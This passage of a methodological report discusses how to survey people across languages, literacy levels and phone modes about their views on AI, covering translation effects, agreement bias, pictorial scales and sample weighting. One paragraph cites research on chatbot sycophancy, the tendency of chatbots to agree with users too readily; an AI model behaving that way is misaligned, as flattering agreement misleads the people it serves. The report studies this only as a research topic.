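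However, if the wording lowers all four answers by 5 points, the data look the same as if Spanish speakers trusted AI 5 points less. The questions would then pass the test even though the comparison was wrong. Some questions should therefore express trust and others distrust, so that a habit of agreeing raises measured trust on some and lowers it on others.

To test the structure properly, organisers need at least four questions per attitude and usually a few hundred participants per language. These tests cannot be applied to one question alone, and many headline results in AI consultations come from a single question, such as whether people trust chatbots more than their elected representatives.

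These checks also cannot detect a concept that the organisers left out. *Surveys Considered Harmful?* (Tahaei, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 44 papers with public surveys about AI and found that the questions often carried Western assumptions about ethics. In 38 of the papers, participants gave no feedback on the survey design, and 11 had no author from the countries in the study. If a questionnaire asks only about individual consent, participants who think a family or village should decide may answer consistently without ever being asked about that view.

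### Finding single questions that behave differently

Analysts can also check questions one at a time by matching people who answered in different languages but have similar total scores, then seeing whether they answer a particular question differently. Suppose that, among people with medium trust on a ten-question scale, 60% of English speakers but only 45% of Spanish speakers agree that "AI companies act responsibly". The groups have similar trust overall, so the 15-point gap suggests a problem with that question. Survey researchers call such a gap differential item functioning.

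This check is worth running in a pilot, while there is still time to change the wording. Analysts who test 20 sound questions at the usual 5% level should expect one false alarm on average, so they need a stricter threshold or a second sample. If most of the questions are faulty, the total score is faulty too, and the sound questions may look like the faulty ones.

A question can be flagged even when it is well translated. Bilinguals may consider the translation excellent and still answer differently in each language, for instance because "responsibly" reminds them of different companies. Translators should check the wording first, and then interviewers can ask a few people in each language what they were thinking of when they answered.

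### Using vignettes to compare scales

Anchoring vignettes are short descriptions of imaginary people, whom participants rate on the same scale as themselves. They help when one group rates more generously than another. Suppose a consultation asks, "How much say do you have in decisions that computers make about you?", on a scale from 1 (none) to 5 (a great deal). It then describes Maria, whose bank's computer has rejected her loan application. She can ask a person to reconsider, but this takes a month.

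An English speaker rates her own say as 3 and that of Maria, the character in a vignette, as 2. A Spanish speaker also rates herself 3 but gives Maria 4. Their self-ratings are the same, but the English speaker thinks she has more say than Maria and the Spanish speaker thinks she has less. Analysts can record whether participants place themselves below, level with or above Maria. Two vignettes in a clear order give five possible positions, and three give seven.

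The method assumes that people judge Maria's situation by the same standard as their own, and that both groups understand her situation in the same way. The second assumption can easily fail, because the vignette also has to be translated, and a month's wait may seem short in one country and outrageous in another. Vignettes also make the questionnaire longer. They suit questions about people's own circumstances better than questions about what AI should do, where participants have no situation of their own to compare with Maria's.

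### What a 12-point gap allows organisers to claim

In the American example, 62% of 1,000 English-language participants and 50% of 1,000 Spanish-language participants agreed with the statement about following the user's wishes. Suppose the organisers then run an experiment with bilinguals in which 57% agree in English and 52% in Spanish. By this estimate, language accounts for 5 points of the original 12-point gap, leaving 7.

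All three numbers are uncertain. The 12-point gap has a margin of error of about 4.3 points. The uncertainty in the remaining 7 points depends mainly on the size of the bilingual experiment:

| Bilinguals in each half | Language effect | Remaining gap | Range for the remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 5 ± 6.9 | 7 ± 8.1 | −1 to 15 |
| 1,000 | 5 ± 4.4 | 7 ± 6.2 | 1 to 13 |
| 2,000 | 5 ± 3.1 | 7 ± 5.3 | 2 to 12 |

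With 400 bilinguals in each half, the organisers could not rule out that language had no effect, or that it explained the whole gap. With 1,000 in each half, they could say: "Among bilinguals, asking in English raised agreement by about 5 points. If language affects other participants in the same way, a gap of about 7 points remains between the two groups."

They could not call the 7 points a cultural difference, because the groups may also differ in age, income and experience of AI. They also would not know which version to correct. Lowering the English result gives 57% in English and 50% in Spanish, while raising the Spanish result gives 62% and 55%. The gap is 7 points either way, but public agreement is 5 points higher in the second case.

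### Why bilinguals may differ from everyone else

Subtracting the 5 points assumes that language affects people who speak only one of the languages as much as it affects bilinguals. Nobody can test this directly, since a person who speaks only Spanish cannot answer in English.

Whether the assumption is reasonable depends on the cause. A mistranslated word probably misleads both groups, so subtracting its effect makes sense. But if answering in English raises agreement by 5 points among native Spanish speakers and lowers it by 5 among native English speakers, L is 0 and F is 5. People in the main consultation who answered in their first language had no foreign-language effect to remove, so the whole 12-point gap should stay.

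In many countries, bilinguals also tend to have more schooling, live in cities and use the internet more. In Kenya, the effects of English on knowledge and participation appeared only among people who spoke it well, so an estimate from fluent bilinguals would be too large for people who struggle with English. Analysts can weight bilinguals to match the rest of the population on age and education, but this does not correct for differences that come from growing up between two cultures.

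Giving a range is safer. If the organisers think the effect among other participants is between 0 and 10 points, the remaining gap is between 2 and 12 points, before allowing for sampling error.

### Language effects in AI preference data

Companies also learn what people want from datasets in which annotators choose between chatbot answers. One of these, Community Alignment, is unusually multilingual. According to *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), 66% of its comparisons are in languages other than English, including French, Italian, Portuguese and Hindi, and 2,582 of its prompts have judgements from at least ten people each. But an Italian annotator and a Hindi-speaking one differ in much more than language, so if they prefer different answers, the dataset alone cannot show why.

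*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) used the dataset to study sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with users too readily, and repeated the analysis on the English part alone. In these 9,432 comparisons, the answer people chose was more agreeable than the alternative 16.5% of the time and less agreeable 15.7% of the time. As in the full dataset, annotators showed hardly any preference for agreeable answers. This does not test whether language changes preferences, because the researchers did not ask the same people, or randomly chosen halves of one group, in two languages.

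Organisers therefore can't take an estimate of the language effect from either paper. They could get one by adding a small experiment to a consultation they are already running. In Nigeria, for example, they could ask participants whether they are comfortable in both English and Hausa, and randomly assign those who are to one of the two languages. They would have to translate the chatbot answers as carefully as the questions, since people may reject an answer only because it sounds clumsy in Hausa.

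The Moral Machine project asked people around the world whom a self-driving car should save in an unavoidable crash. Bialek and colleagues similarly warn that researchers who want to derive universal rules from projects like this could mistake an effect of language for a difference in values.

### Whether a language shift is an error

Costa and colleagues begin from the view that the language of a moral question should not matter as long as people understand it. On this view, a person has one set of values, and any change in their answers between languages is measurement error. This view suits organisers who need a single result, for instance to write one set of rules for a chatbot.

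By contrast, Lee (2001), in *Language-of-Interview Effects and Latino Mass Opinion*, found that measurement error, differences between samples and the wish to give acceptable answers could not fully explain why Latinos answered differently in English and Spanish. He concluded that each language evokes its own meanings and experiences of being Latino in the US. The dissertation *Political Implications of Bilingual Cognition* describes the resulting problem for researchers, who must either work out which attitudes are the "true" ones or measure attitudes separately in each language. Anderson, in *Linguistics and the Debility of Political Science*, calls the Estonian experiments ingenious but argues that surveys record variation in context, not beliefs or attitudes.

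Researchers also disagree about whether people reason better or worse in a foreign language. In the classroom experiment, 60% of a subgroup answering in a foreign language solved at least one of three logic problems, compared with 47% of those answering in their own. Larger datasets have since shown no such advantage. *Does a Foreign Language Make Us More Rational, or Just Less Capable* links the shift to which reasons and norms come readily to mind, and cites evidence that interfering with people's thinking makes their moral reasoning thinner. If that is right, organisers should not favour foreign-language answers for seeming more detached.

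A good practical reason to keep some language differences is that people use chatbots in a particular language, so what they say in Swahili may be the best guide to how they want a chatbot to behave in Swahili. But the COVID-19 experiment shows the danger of assuming that every shift reflects people's genuine values. If people supported health measures less in Spanish because they had seen poorer information in Spanish, a chatbot trained on those answers could reproduce the effects of the misinformation.

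A few weeks after the first interview, organisers can ask a small group of bilingual participants the same questions in their other language, then show each person both answers and ask about any difference. One person might say they misunderstood the question in English, which reveals an error. Another might say they were thinking about their parents when they answered in Swahili, and want to keep both answers, which the organisers should then report separately. People can invent explanations afterwards, so these interviews are better for finding faulty questions than for proving why an answer changed.

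The effect on an overall result may be small. If 30% of participants are bilingual and English raises their agreement by 5 points, moving all of them from Spanish to English raises overall agreement by 1.5 points. Organisers could reasonably mention this in the methods section if the result is 58%, but should put it next to the headline if the result is 51%.

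## Asking questions of people who read little or nothing

Even a well-translated question can fail when an interviewer reads it aloud. Readers can look back at the options and see that "strongly agree" sits at one end of a row, but listeners have to remember the options and their order. OpenAI's participants ranked four chatbot replies. If each reply had 100 words, reading all four aloud would take nearly three minutes, and people would have to remember the first while judging the fourth.

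### Why reading the questionnaire aloud is not enough

Short statements can also confuse people. According to *Cross-cultural adaptation and psychometric properties of the Herth Hope Index in Kinyarwanda*, interviewers in Rwanda confused people by reading out "I have a positive outlook towards life". Presumably the interviewers seemed to be describing themselves. Asking "Do you feel hopeful about your life?" avoids that problem.

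Many people also agree with whatever they hear. *Challenges to capture the big five personality traits in non-WEIRD populations* (Laajaj et al., 2019) analysed face-to-face surveys of 94,751 people in 23 low- and middle-income countries and found that common personality questions generally failed to measure the intended traits. Some people strongly agreed with both a statement and its opposite (reported by the US broadcaster Connecticut Public, 2019), and agreement was more common in countries with less education. *Acquiescence bias inflates estimates of conspiratorial beliefs and political misperceptions* suggests that some people default to agreeing when a question is new to them, as most questions about AI would be.

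Suppose 20% of participants agree with every statement and the rest are evenly split on whether chatbots should give medical advice. Then 60% will agree that chatbots should give it, and 60% will also agree that chatbots should leave it to doctors. An organiser who used only one of these statements would wrongly report that most participants held that view.

Number scales cause more obvious errors. Pathak, Sharma and Jensen (2018) asked 202 adults in Nepal to rate their average and worst pain on four scales in *The utility and validity of pain intensity rating scales*. Six in ten had five years of schooling or less. The researchers counted an answer as wrong if, for instance, the person gave two answers or rated their worst pain below their average pain.

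| Scale | Wrong or missing answers | Preferred by |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers from 0 to 10 | 64% | 12% |
| Slider on a 10 cm line | 33% | 15% |
| Six descriptions, from "no pain" to "very severe" | 24% | 19% |
| Six drawn faces | 18% | 38% |

More than half of the errors on the number scale came from people who gave a range, such as "one to two". An interviewer could record the midpoint, which would cut the error rate to about 28%. But a quarter of participants could not give any number, even after hearing the instructions three times. Age may explain part of this, since nearly half of them were 60 or over.

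Some people may reject a hypothetical case, for instance by saying that they have no such program and can't know what it should do. There is little direct evidence on how often this happens with questions about AI. The closest is in *Survey Practice in Non-Survey-Literate Populations* (Massey, 2025), which describes 80 test interviews in Rio de Janeiro about schooling for disabled children. The participants, mostly mothers with very little education, had more trouble with abstract opinion questions than with questions about their own lives. One woman could not say whether she agreed that regular schools would need "extensive adaptation", even after the interviewer rephrased the statement. But she did think that a teacher with 40 children would not have enough patience for two disabled ones.

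### Short questions in two steps

The difference between "agree" and "strongly agree" is often hard to explain. In the World Bank's *Do you agree or disagree?*, David Evans recalls watching an interviewer in Nigeria try repeatedly to explain it during a pilot. His team switched to plain "agree" or "disagree" the next day and found it much less painful. One of Massey's participants thought that a person either agreed or disagreed, with no degrees of agreement.

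People may say they understand a question when they don't. In *A mixed methods approach to adapting and evaluating the functional assessment*, a test of a Swahili health questionnaire, 37 of 38 people said they understood the questions, but several could not tell "a little bit", "somewhat" and "quite a bit" apart. Interviewers learn more by having people repeat the question in their own words.

The research organisation IDinsight tried several versions of a Likert scale in rural India, mostly with farmers. *Using the Likert Scale to understand open defecation in India* reports that people who could not read struggled to separate "completely agree" from "somewhat agree", and that hearing the same options for 20 questions irritated them. The most successful version repeated the content of the question in every option: "Yes, it is very difficult", "It is difficult but not very difficult" and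 "It is not difficult at all". Interviewers had to speak more, and people still found the middle option harder than the other two.

A two-step question doesn't offer a middle option at first. The interviewer asks which of two sides the person prefers, then whether they prefer it a lot or a little. This gives four possible answers, but people only have to keep two in mind at a time. The evidence above supports the separate parts of this method, but none of these teams tested the two steps together against a single scale.

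Organisers may lose little by offering fewer options. Evans's post cites an experiment with 360 American undergraduates in which answers were as consistent after three weeks on a two-option scale as on a 19-option one. Seven people with low literacy who tested the questionnaire in *Patient readiness for shared decision making about treatment* asked for three options instead of five. Its developers refused because they believed a reliable questionnaire needs at least four. Two-step questions would satisfy both the testers and the developers.

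### Pictures and objects

Pictures help some people, but they need as much testing as words. IDinsight added a traffic light to its scale, and participants tended to choose whichever colour the interviewer's finger touched first. Farmers did not associate red, amber and green with the same things as the researchers did.

Luetke Lanfer, Reifegerste and Kargbo (2021), in *Collecting quantitative experimental data from a non-WEIRD population*, used a drawing of stairs to record answers in a handwashing survey of 233 people in rural Sierra Leone, about 80% of whom had no formal education. The drawing had improved answers in the pilot, but most people in the main survey still had difficulty with it. Some stopped using the stairs after a few questions and said yes or no instead, while others pointed to one step and gave an explanation that contradicted it. Questions containing a "not" confused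 people most, so organisers who ask about both sides of an issue should word each side positively.

Containers filled to different levels may work better, because people can see that a fuller glass holds more. The Rwandan team replaced the agree-disagree options with cups of water and found that people interpreted them in much the same way. In *Health literacy among self‐help leprosy group members reduces stereotype endorsement*, researchers in Nepal used five glasses for three questions about stigma. The answers had an internal consistency of 0.60 in the first round and 0.76 in the second, on a measure where 1 is perfect and researchers usually want at least 0.7. These scores are passable, but the study had no comparison group without the glasses.

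Faces worked well in Nepal because pain shows on a face. An opinion about AI has no natural facial expression, and people might think the smiling face is the correct answer. *Pictorial Assessment of Health-Related Quality of Life* also found that middle categories such as "good" and "fair" were hard to draw, so it illustrated only the two ends.

### Comparing two things at a time

Asking people to choose between two concrete options avoids both rating scales and statements to agree or disagree with. Health researchers often use such choices to learn how people want a service to work. *The effectiveness and cost-effectiveness of community-based lay distribution of HIV self-tests* describes plans for two of these experiments in Malawi and Zambia, with about 500 people each. Because the test kit was unfamiliar, interviewers would first demonstrate how to use it. The paper is a study plan, so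 it gives no error rates.

Ranking four chatbot replies takes six paired comparisons. Each participant can judge two or three of the pairs, and analysts can combine the answers into a ranking.

Asking people to choose between two replies at a time also helps detect guessing. Someone who prefers reply A to B, B to C, and C to A has made circular choices. Three random choices are circular a quarter of the time, since two of the eight possible patterns are circular. If 10% of participants make circular choices, up to 40% may be guessing. The true share is probably lower, because people who find the replies about equally good can also contradict themselves.

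### Using beans to express likelihood

Some questions about AI are about likelihood, such as whether a participant expects to lose work to a machine. *Measuring subjective expectations in developing countries* (Delavande, Giné and McKenzie, 2011) reviewed surveys that had asked poor people for probabilities. It found that people were generally willing to answer, usually with the help of beans or stones, and that most followed the basic rules of probability. Survey designers had often avoided such questions because they feared that people who could not read would not understand them, or that the questions would take too long.

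*Eliciting Survival Expectations of the Elderly in Low-Income Countries* (Delavande, Lee and Menon, 2017) describes a survey of 467 Indians aged 45 and over, nearly half of whom had no schooling. The interviewer gave each person ten beans and explained that leaving the plate empty meant the event would certainly not happen, putting five beans on it meant the event was as likely as not, and putting all ten meant it was certain. The whole set of questions took about five minutes, and about 87% of people answered those on their own chances of survival.

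Before those questions, people used the beans to show how likely they were to go to the market within two days and within two weeks. About 21% put down more beans for two days than for two weeks, which is a mistake because the two weeks include the two days. The interviewers explained the mistake and asked again, after which only 20 of 447 people repeated it. However, the explanation told people to put more beans for two weeks, so they may only have been following instructions. The same error occurred in 9% of answers in *Touching beliefs*, which tested a touchscreen slider as an alternative to beans.

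People had more trouble with a question about a board game. Only 35% chose numbers of beans for winning and losing that added up to ten, as they should have. Organisers should therefore be wary of subtracting the answer for one outcome from ten to get the chance of the opposite outcome.

Wording also affected people's answers. The researchers randomly asked people either how likely they were to be alive in ten years or how likely they were to have died by then. The first wording produced estimates of survival that were 11 percentage points higher. Asking about keeping a job could likewise give a different result from asking about losing it, so organisers should randomise the wording and report the results for both versions.

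Someone who puts down five beans out of ten may think the chances are equal or may simply not know. Interviewers can ask which they mean. Gouret (2015), in *What can we learn from the fifties?*, warns that surveys of this kind collect too many answers of 50%, some of them uninformative. Beans are a poor tool for moral questions, where a larger number has no clear meaning.

### Recorded questions for private answers

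People may not want an interviewer or a relative to hear what they think about police cameras or government use of AI. Recorded questions let them answer privately without reading. The University of Michigan's *Appendix F* describes a survey about caste in rural India in which people listened to statements through headphones. A picture, such as a clock, marked each question on the answer sheet. People chose between drawings of thumbs that showed four levels of agreement, then put the sheet in a locked ballot box.

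When people answer questions in private, the interviewer can't see that someone is confused. In *Private but Misunderstood?*, Park, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024) asked women in rural Liberia and Malawi about violence by their partners, either face to face or in a private self-interview. An earlier version of the paper reported that about a third of the women gave wrong answers to basic screening questions in the self-interviews. Answers to harmless questions, which nobody had a reason to hide, also changed. Self-interviewing raised reported violence by 13 percentage points in Malawi, from 20%, and by a statistically uncertain 4 points in Liberia, from 39%.

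Greater honesty could explain such increases, but so could guessing. If a share g of people answer yes or no at random, and a share p of the others say yes, the result is:

Recorded share = (1 − g) × p + g / 2

If a third of respondents guess, a rate of 20% becomes 30%, and a rate of 39% becomes about 43%. These increases of 10 and 4 points are close to what Park and colleagues found, but the comparison is rough because their measure counted a woman if she said yes to any of several questions.

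Innovations for Poverty Action's *Are People or Computers Better at Asking Difficult Questions* is more favourable to recorded questions, which it says appear to produce more reports of violence. In one comparison among 2,700 Rwandan women, the increase was not always statistically significant. A higher figure does not show which method is more accurate. Organisers who use recordings should include a few questions with known answers, such as whether the participant is sitting indoors, and count how many people get them wrong. Phone surveys in which people press keys to answer need the same check.

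### When people don't know what AI is

Organisers should record literacy and familiarity with AI separately, because simpler wording addresses only low literacy. Someone can read well without knowing what AI is, and a person who can't read may use a talking chatbot every day.

Gallup tested its AI questions in Colombia, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom before using them in more than 140 countries. It began by asking people what AI meant to them. Lau and Nugroho report that most described chatbots and some South Africans called all AI "ChatGPT". Answers to a general question about AI may therefore be poor evidence of what people think about software that decides on loans or benefits, unless the interviewer describes such software.

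Gallup first tried defining AI as something that "enables computers or other devices to do things that usually require human thinking". This confused people more than it helped. The final definition lists common uses, such as writing text, making images and answering questions, and names tools familiar in each country. An expert group at ITU likewise recommends asking about specific activities or areas of use. But with local examples, people in different countries don't hear quite the same question, and Gallup plans to check whether the answers remain comparable.

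Gallup also dropped a question about whether AI made people more hopeful or more worried. Many felt both, including an Indian woman who said she was 70% hopeful and 30% worried. Interviewers now ask a separate yes-or-no question about each feeling. This is a good reason to make people choose between two options only when both can't be true, as with two replies a chatbot could give. However, people who tend to agree may say yes to every feeling, so organisers should publish how many people do that.

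Gallup skips questions about AI for anyone who has not heard of it. This keeps guesses out of the results, but it also leaves out most people in countries such as Malawi. A consultation on values could keep that screen for general questions about AI and ask everyone about concrete situations.

### Explaining AI without planting an opinion

If interviewers don't explain AI, people who have never heard of it may guess, or answer about something else. But the examples interviewers use to explain it, such as helping farmers identify crop diseases or faking voices, can sway people for or against it. A chatbot demonstration can also sway people in favour of AI, because it usually shows the chatbot working well.

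The effect of an explanation can last. In *Mortality Risk Information, Survival Expectations and Sexual Behaviours*, researchers gave randomly chosen adults in rural Malawi accurate information about death rates, and it still affected their expectations of survival a year later. Organisers who explain AI to people and later survey them again should not treat them as typical of people who have had no explanation.

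Instead of arguing about which approach is right, organisers can use both and measure the difference. Suppose they randomly choose 500 of 1,000 people to hear a short explanation, then ask everyone whether AI will mostly help or mostly harm people like them:

| Answer | No explanation | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly help | 30% | 45% |
| Mostly harm | 20% | 40% |
| Don't know | 50% | 15% |

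The explanation raised the share of people answering "mostly help" by 15 points, with a margin of error of about 6 points. But among people who gave an opinion, the share of optimists fell from 60% to 53%, a change within the margin of error of about 8 points. In this example, the explanation clearly led more people to give an opinion, but there is no firm evidence that it pushed them toward one side.

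A third group helps show whether the choice of example matters. One explanation could mention a program that writes letters and the other a program that fakes voices, with everything else the same. If 50% say "mostly help" after the first and 38% after the second, the example alone accounts for the 12-point difference, and organisers should not present either figure as settled public opinion.

### Turning a written choice into a spoken one

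Here is a written item of the kind that AI companies use:

*A user tells an AI assistant that her two-year-old has had a fever since last night and asks for guidance. Response A explains how to care for the child at home and lists the symptoms that require medical attention. Response B states that the assistant cannot provide medical advice and recommends consulting a professional. Rate your preference from 1 (A is much better) to 7 (B is much better).*

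Organisers could convert it as follows:

1. Decide what the item is about, which here is whether a program should give health advice or leave that to a health worker. Cut differences in tone or politeness, or people may choose the friendlier reply.
2. Replace "user" with a named person and "AI assistant" with a description of what the program does.
3. Reduce each reply to one sentence of similar length. Put down an ordinary object for each, such as a cup and a spoon, so people can point to their choice.
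4. Ask the participant to repeat the two replies. If they mix them up, read them once more and record that this was necessary.
5. Ask which reply is better, then whether it is much better or a little better.
6. Give the interviewer separate codes for "both", "neither", "no opinion", "did not understand" and "refused", without reading these aloud.
7. Ask for the reason. Someone may reject the health worker only because the clinic is a day's walk away, which would be a view about clinics more than about AI.

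The interviewer would then read:

*Amina's small child has had a fever since last night. She speaks to her phone and asks what to do. A computer program answers her, not a person. It could tell her how to care for the child and when to go to the clinic. Or it could tell her only to go and ask a health worker. Which answer is better for Amina?*

Half the participants should hear the replies in the opposite order, because people may favour whichever they heard last. If 52% choose the advice when they hear it first and 64% when they hear it second, the average is 58% and the order moves the result by 6 points either way.

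The spoken version of a question may not measure quite the same thing as the written one. To find out, organisers can randomly assign people who read well to one version or the other. If the results differ, they should use the spoken version for everyone. Otherwise they could mistake a change in wording for a difference between people who read and people who don't.

### Consent without a form

Reading a form aloud and asking for a signature is weak consent if the person cannot check what they are signing. In Nepal, a witness signed for participants who could not write. In Sierra Leone, researchers gathered the 60 participants in each village and explained the study in their preferred language. Neighbours who could read compared the explanation with the English form, and participants discussed it among themselves. Those who could not write then gave a thumbprint in front of an impartial witness.

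The neighbours provided a useful check, but refusing in front of a whole village can be hard, especially when the chief has helped to choose the participants. Interviewers could use the meeting to give information, and ask each person for a decision in private.

In an AI consultation, the interviewer should say who is paying for it, whether a company will use the answers to train a product, what will happen to any voice recording, and that people can skip questions or stop. The interviewer should also explain that taking part won't bring other help. One of Massey's participants, just out of prison, kept asking the interviewers for a job, and others hoped for better school places for their children. Asking people to explain in their own words what will happen to their answers tests their understanding better than asking whether they agree. A recorded "yes" or a witness's signature can then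 document their decision.

Anonymity also needs a method that works without reading. Luetke Lanfer and colleagues gave people numbered cards to bring back six months later. Of 291 people, 28 had lost their card and 76 brought the wrong number, partly because they had compared cards and could not tell them apart afterwards. The researchers could not match 45 of them to their first interviews. They suggest letting people choose simple pictures instead.

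### How "don't know" answers make a group disappear

Analysts often combine or drop missing answers. In June 2026, Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) put "don't know" answers given by phone in the same category as refusals and skipped questions. That may do little harm when few people give such answers. But in Rio de Janeiro, some people said "I don't know" because they had not understood the question and were embarrassed to admit it, so combining their answers with refusals would hide a fault in the questionnaire.

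Neutral answers can also hide the lack of an opinion. Evans describes a British survey of about 3,000 people in which interviewers followed up every "neither agree nor disagree" and found that the vast majority of those who gave that answer had no opinion.

When analysts keep only people who answered every question, losses add up quickly. Suppose 200 of 1,000 participants read little or nothing, and each of them has a 10% chance of failing to answer any given question, compared with 2% for everyone else. If failures are independent, 35% of the first group and 82% of the second will complete ten questions. The first group then makes up less than a tenth of the remaining sample, down from a fifth. Weighting can restore its share, but only by using the 70 members who answered every question to represent all 200.

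In Nepal, Pathak and colleagues concluded that all four pain scales were valid, but their analysis could include only people who had used every scale correctly, which was 34% of participants for average pain and 43% for worst pain. A consultation that reports its results by literacy should give the number of usable answers from each group next to every percentage. If most people in one group could not answer a question, organisers should fix it and ask it again before publishing a figure for that group.

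## Interviewing people by phone

Phone interviews can include people who are offline or can't read, and they cost much less than sending interviewers to people's homes. But phone samples in poorer countries usually contain too many men, city dwellers and educated people.

If offline people's answers in low-income countries differ from online people's by 20 points, a web survey there would be off by 13.6 points. If the 43% of people aged ten and over who own no mobile phone differ from phone owners by the same amount, a phone survey would be off by 8.6 points. Phoning would therefore remove more than a third of the error. This estimate doesn't account for people who have a phone but don't answer.

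### Finding numbers to call

Random digit dialling can reach any phone in the country, but many of the generated numbers don't work. *Remote Surveying in a Pandemic* (Henderson and Rosenbaum, 2020), a review of studies from low- and middle-income countries, found that only 19% of these numbers connected, compared with 63% of numbers from existing lists. Organisers can avoid many failed calls by buying active numbers from a network operator, usually through a survey firm. These lists may omit new numbers and so miss some migrants and young people.

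Another option is to call people who gave their number in an earlier household survey. Interviewers for these surveys visit randomly selected homes, so analysts also know something about the households that have no phone. The World Bank handbook *Mobile Phone Panel Surveys in Developing Countries* (2016) describes a first visit in person, when the team hands out phones and solar chargers. This brings in people without phones but requires visiting every household first.

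In Henderson and Rosenbaum's review, live interviewers completed interviews with 56% of numbers from existing lists and 33% of randomly dialled numbers. The rate in individual surveys can be much lower. For *In Search of the Optimal Mode for Mobile Phone Surveys*, Lau, Cronberg and colleagues (2019) called 36,992 random numbers in Nigeria and completed 3,785 interviews, or 10%. They report a response rate of 15% because the standard formula leaves out an estimated share of dead numbers. The 10% is the better figure for budgeting, since interviewers have to dial the dead numbers too.

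### From the first call to the interview

The interviewer first has to find a shared language. In Lau and colleagues' survey, interviewers who met a language barrier immediately handed the call to a colleague. Even so, 77% of people answered in English and only 13% in Hausa, the language of about a third of Afrobarometer's face-to-face interviews in Nigeria. Some people may have continued in English because they could manage it. Interviewers can avoid this by asking at the start which language the person prefers. If nobody on the team speaks it, they should record that as the reason for the lost interview.

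Some people miss calls because they have turned their phones off to save the battery or because the local mobile tower has lost power. Nearly half the towers in sub-Saharan Africa lose power for at least six hours a day, according to a 2020 industry estimate. Calling again on another day and at a different hour may reach these people. *Characterising social contacts under COVID-19 control measures in Africa*, a survey in 18 countries, filled quotas by gender and by urban or rural residence without repeated callbacks, which favours people who are easy to reach.

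Airtime payments of less than $1 raise response rates by about 5 percentage points, and larger ones add little more. A text message before the call adds 3 to 8 points, though presumably mostly among people who can read it.

### Live interviewers, recordings and text messages

Organisers can replace the interviewer with text messages or interactive voice response (IVR), in which people hear recorded questions and press keys to answer. Lau and colleagues tried interviewers, text messages and IVR in Nigeria in 2016 and 2017, and compared the participants with those in a large household survey from 2013.

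| | Live interviewer | IVR | Text message | Household survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions asked | 86 | 12 | 12 | Not comparable |
| Completed interviews per 1,000 numbers | 102 | 19 | 1.5 | Not by phone |
| Finished after passing the age question | 89% | 85% | 63% | Not comparable |
| Women | 33% | 28% | 36% | 53% |
| No schooling | 5% | 8% | 3% | 39% |
| Live in a village | 19% | 24% | 21% | 57% |
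| Aged 50 to 64 | 7% | 2% | 3% | 17% |

Live interviewers persuaded far more people to take part and kept them through a questionnaire seven times as long, but their sample was hardly more representative. Of the people who took part by interactive voice response (IVR), 81% said they read "very well", even though IVR in theory suits people who can't read.

Many people drop out of interactive voice response (IVR) surveys at the start. *Evaluation of Gaining Cooperation Methods for IVR Surveys* cites earlier surveys in which 8% to 31% of those who picked up chose a language, and only 23% to 50% of those who chose one finished. *Automated and Interviewer-Administered Mobile Phone Surveys in Burkina Faso* reports a randomised comparison from 2017. Live calls had a higher response rate and distorted the sample less than hybrid calls, where an interviewer hands over to a recording. The women in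 that study had already met an interviewer in person and given their phone numbers, which may be why the result differs from Nigeria's.

Published costs vary widely:

| Where and when | Live interviewer | IVR | Text message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average across low- and middle-income countries, in 2020 US dollars | $11.97 | $4.86 | $7.75 |
| Monthly surveys in Peru and Honduras, published in 2015 | $25 | $17 | $8 |
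| Nigeria, 2016 and 2017, relative cost for 3,000 interviews | 100 | 43 | 24 |

The averages come from Henderson and Rosenbaum and probably make live interviews look too cheap. Most of the live surveys called people from existing lists, while most of the IVR surveys used random dialling or operators' lists, and some studies left out fixed costs. The Nigerian comparison makes live interviews look too expensive, because the live survey had 86 questions and the others had 12. The text-message average rests on very few studies.

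Text and IVR interviews in the Philippines cost about a quarter as much as in-person interviews, according to IDinsight's *Insights for effective SMS/IVR surveys*. *Six Years of High-Frequency Phone Surveys* (Gourlay, Ambel and colleagues, 2026) draws on more than 200,000 phone interviews in six African countries. It concludes that combining phone and in-person surveys costs substantially less per interview than in-person surveys alone.

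For an AI consultation, live interviews are usually worth the extra money. Many participants will need someone to repeat a question or explain what a chatbot is, and a recording can replay a question but can't explain it.

### Who is still missing after weighting

*Can Remote Survey Methods Yield Nationally Representative Samples in LMICs?* (Collins, Contreras and colleagues, 2024) compared 31 surveys in nine countries with official household surveys. The table gives the average difference from the household surveys in percentage points, before and after weighting.

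| Group | Share in household surveys | Random dialling | Household-survey lists | Social media |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 53% | −5, then +3 | 0, then 0 | −16, then −6 |
| Aged 55 and over | 20% | −12, then −7 | 0, then −3 | −10, then −7 |
| Did not complete primary school | 27% | −20, then −7 | +2, then −1 | −25, then −25 |
| Live in a major city | 36% | +9, then −3 | −5, then 0 | +29, then +31 |
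| Employed before the pandemic | 65% | +8, then +7 | +2, then +1 | No data |

The phone samples resembled the population much more closely than the social media samples, which included almost nobody without secondary schooling. Weighting barely improved the social media samples. Among the phone samples, those drawn from household survey lists did better than those from random dialling, although the education result for the lists appears to come from Kenya alone.

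Weighting largely corrected the education gap in the randomly dialled samples but hardly changed the surplus of employed people. Weights work well for the traits analysts use to build them and for closely related traits. Opinions about AI are more like employment in this respect, because no census records them, so analysts can't assume that a sample with balanced age and education figures also has representative opinions.

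Lau and colleagues could check one answer against official records. About 32% of Nigerian adults voted in the 2015 presidential election, but 68% of IVR participants and 59% of text participants said they had. After weighting by age, gender, education and village residence, the figures were 72% and 60%. People often claim to have voted when they haven't, so the error doesn't all come from the sample. Weighting also made the estimates less precise. With design effects of 3.1 and 4.0, the effective sample size was about 590 for the 1,818 IVR interviews and about 690 for the 2,759 text interviews.

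### When the head of the household answers

Phone surveys that draw their numbers from a household list can reach the right households but interview an unrepresentative set of people within them. Brubaker, Kilic and Wollburg (2021), in *Representativeness of individual-level data in COVID-19 phone surveys*, studied phone surveys in Ethiopia, Malawi, Nigeria and Uganda that drew their numbers from earlier household surveys. Because both surveys identified each person, they could compare phone respondents with all adults in the original sample. Between 60% and 93% of the households called gave an interview. Household heads made up 74% to 83% of respondents but only 33% to 39% of adults. In Nigeria, 27% of respondents were women.

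The researchers then used traits such as age, schooling, phone ownership and position in the household to estimate each adult's chance of being the respondent, and gave more weight to respondents with a low chance. The table shows how much the sample differed from the adult population, in percentage points, before and after weighting.

| Group | Ethiopia | Malawi | Nigeria | Uganda |
|---|---|---|---|---|
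| Household heads | +45.7, then +20.9 | +44.6, then +10.0 | +50.1, then +12.0 | +36.6, then +7.2 |
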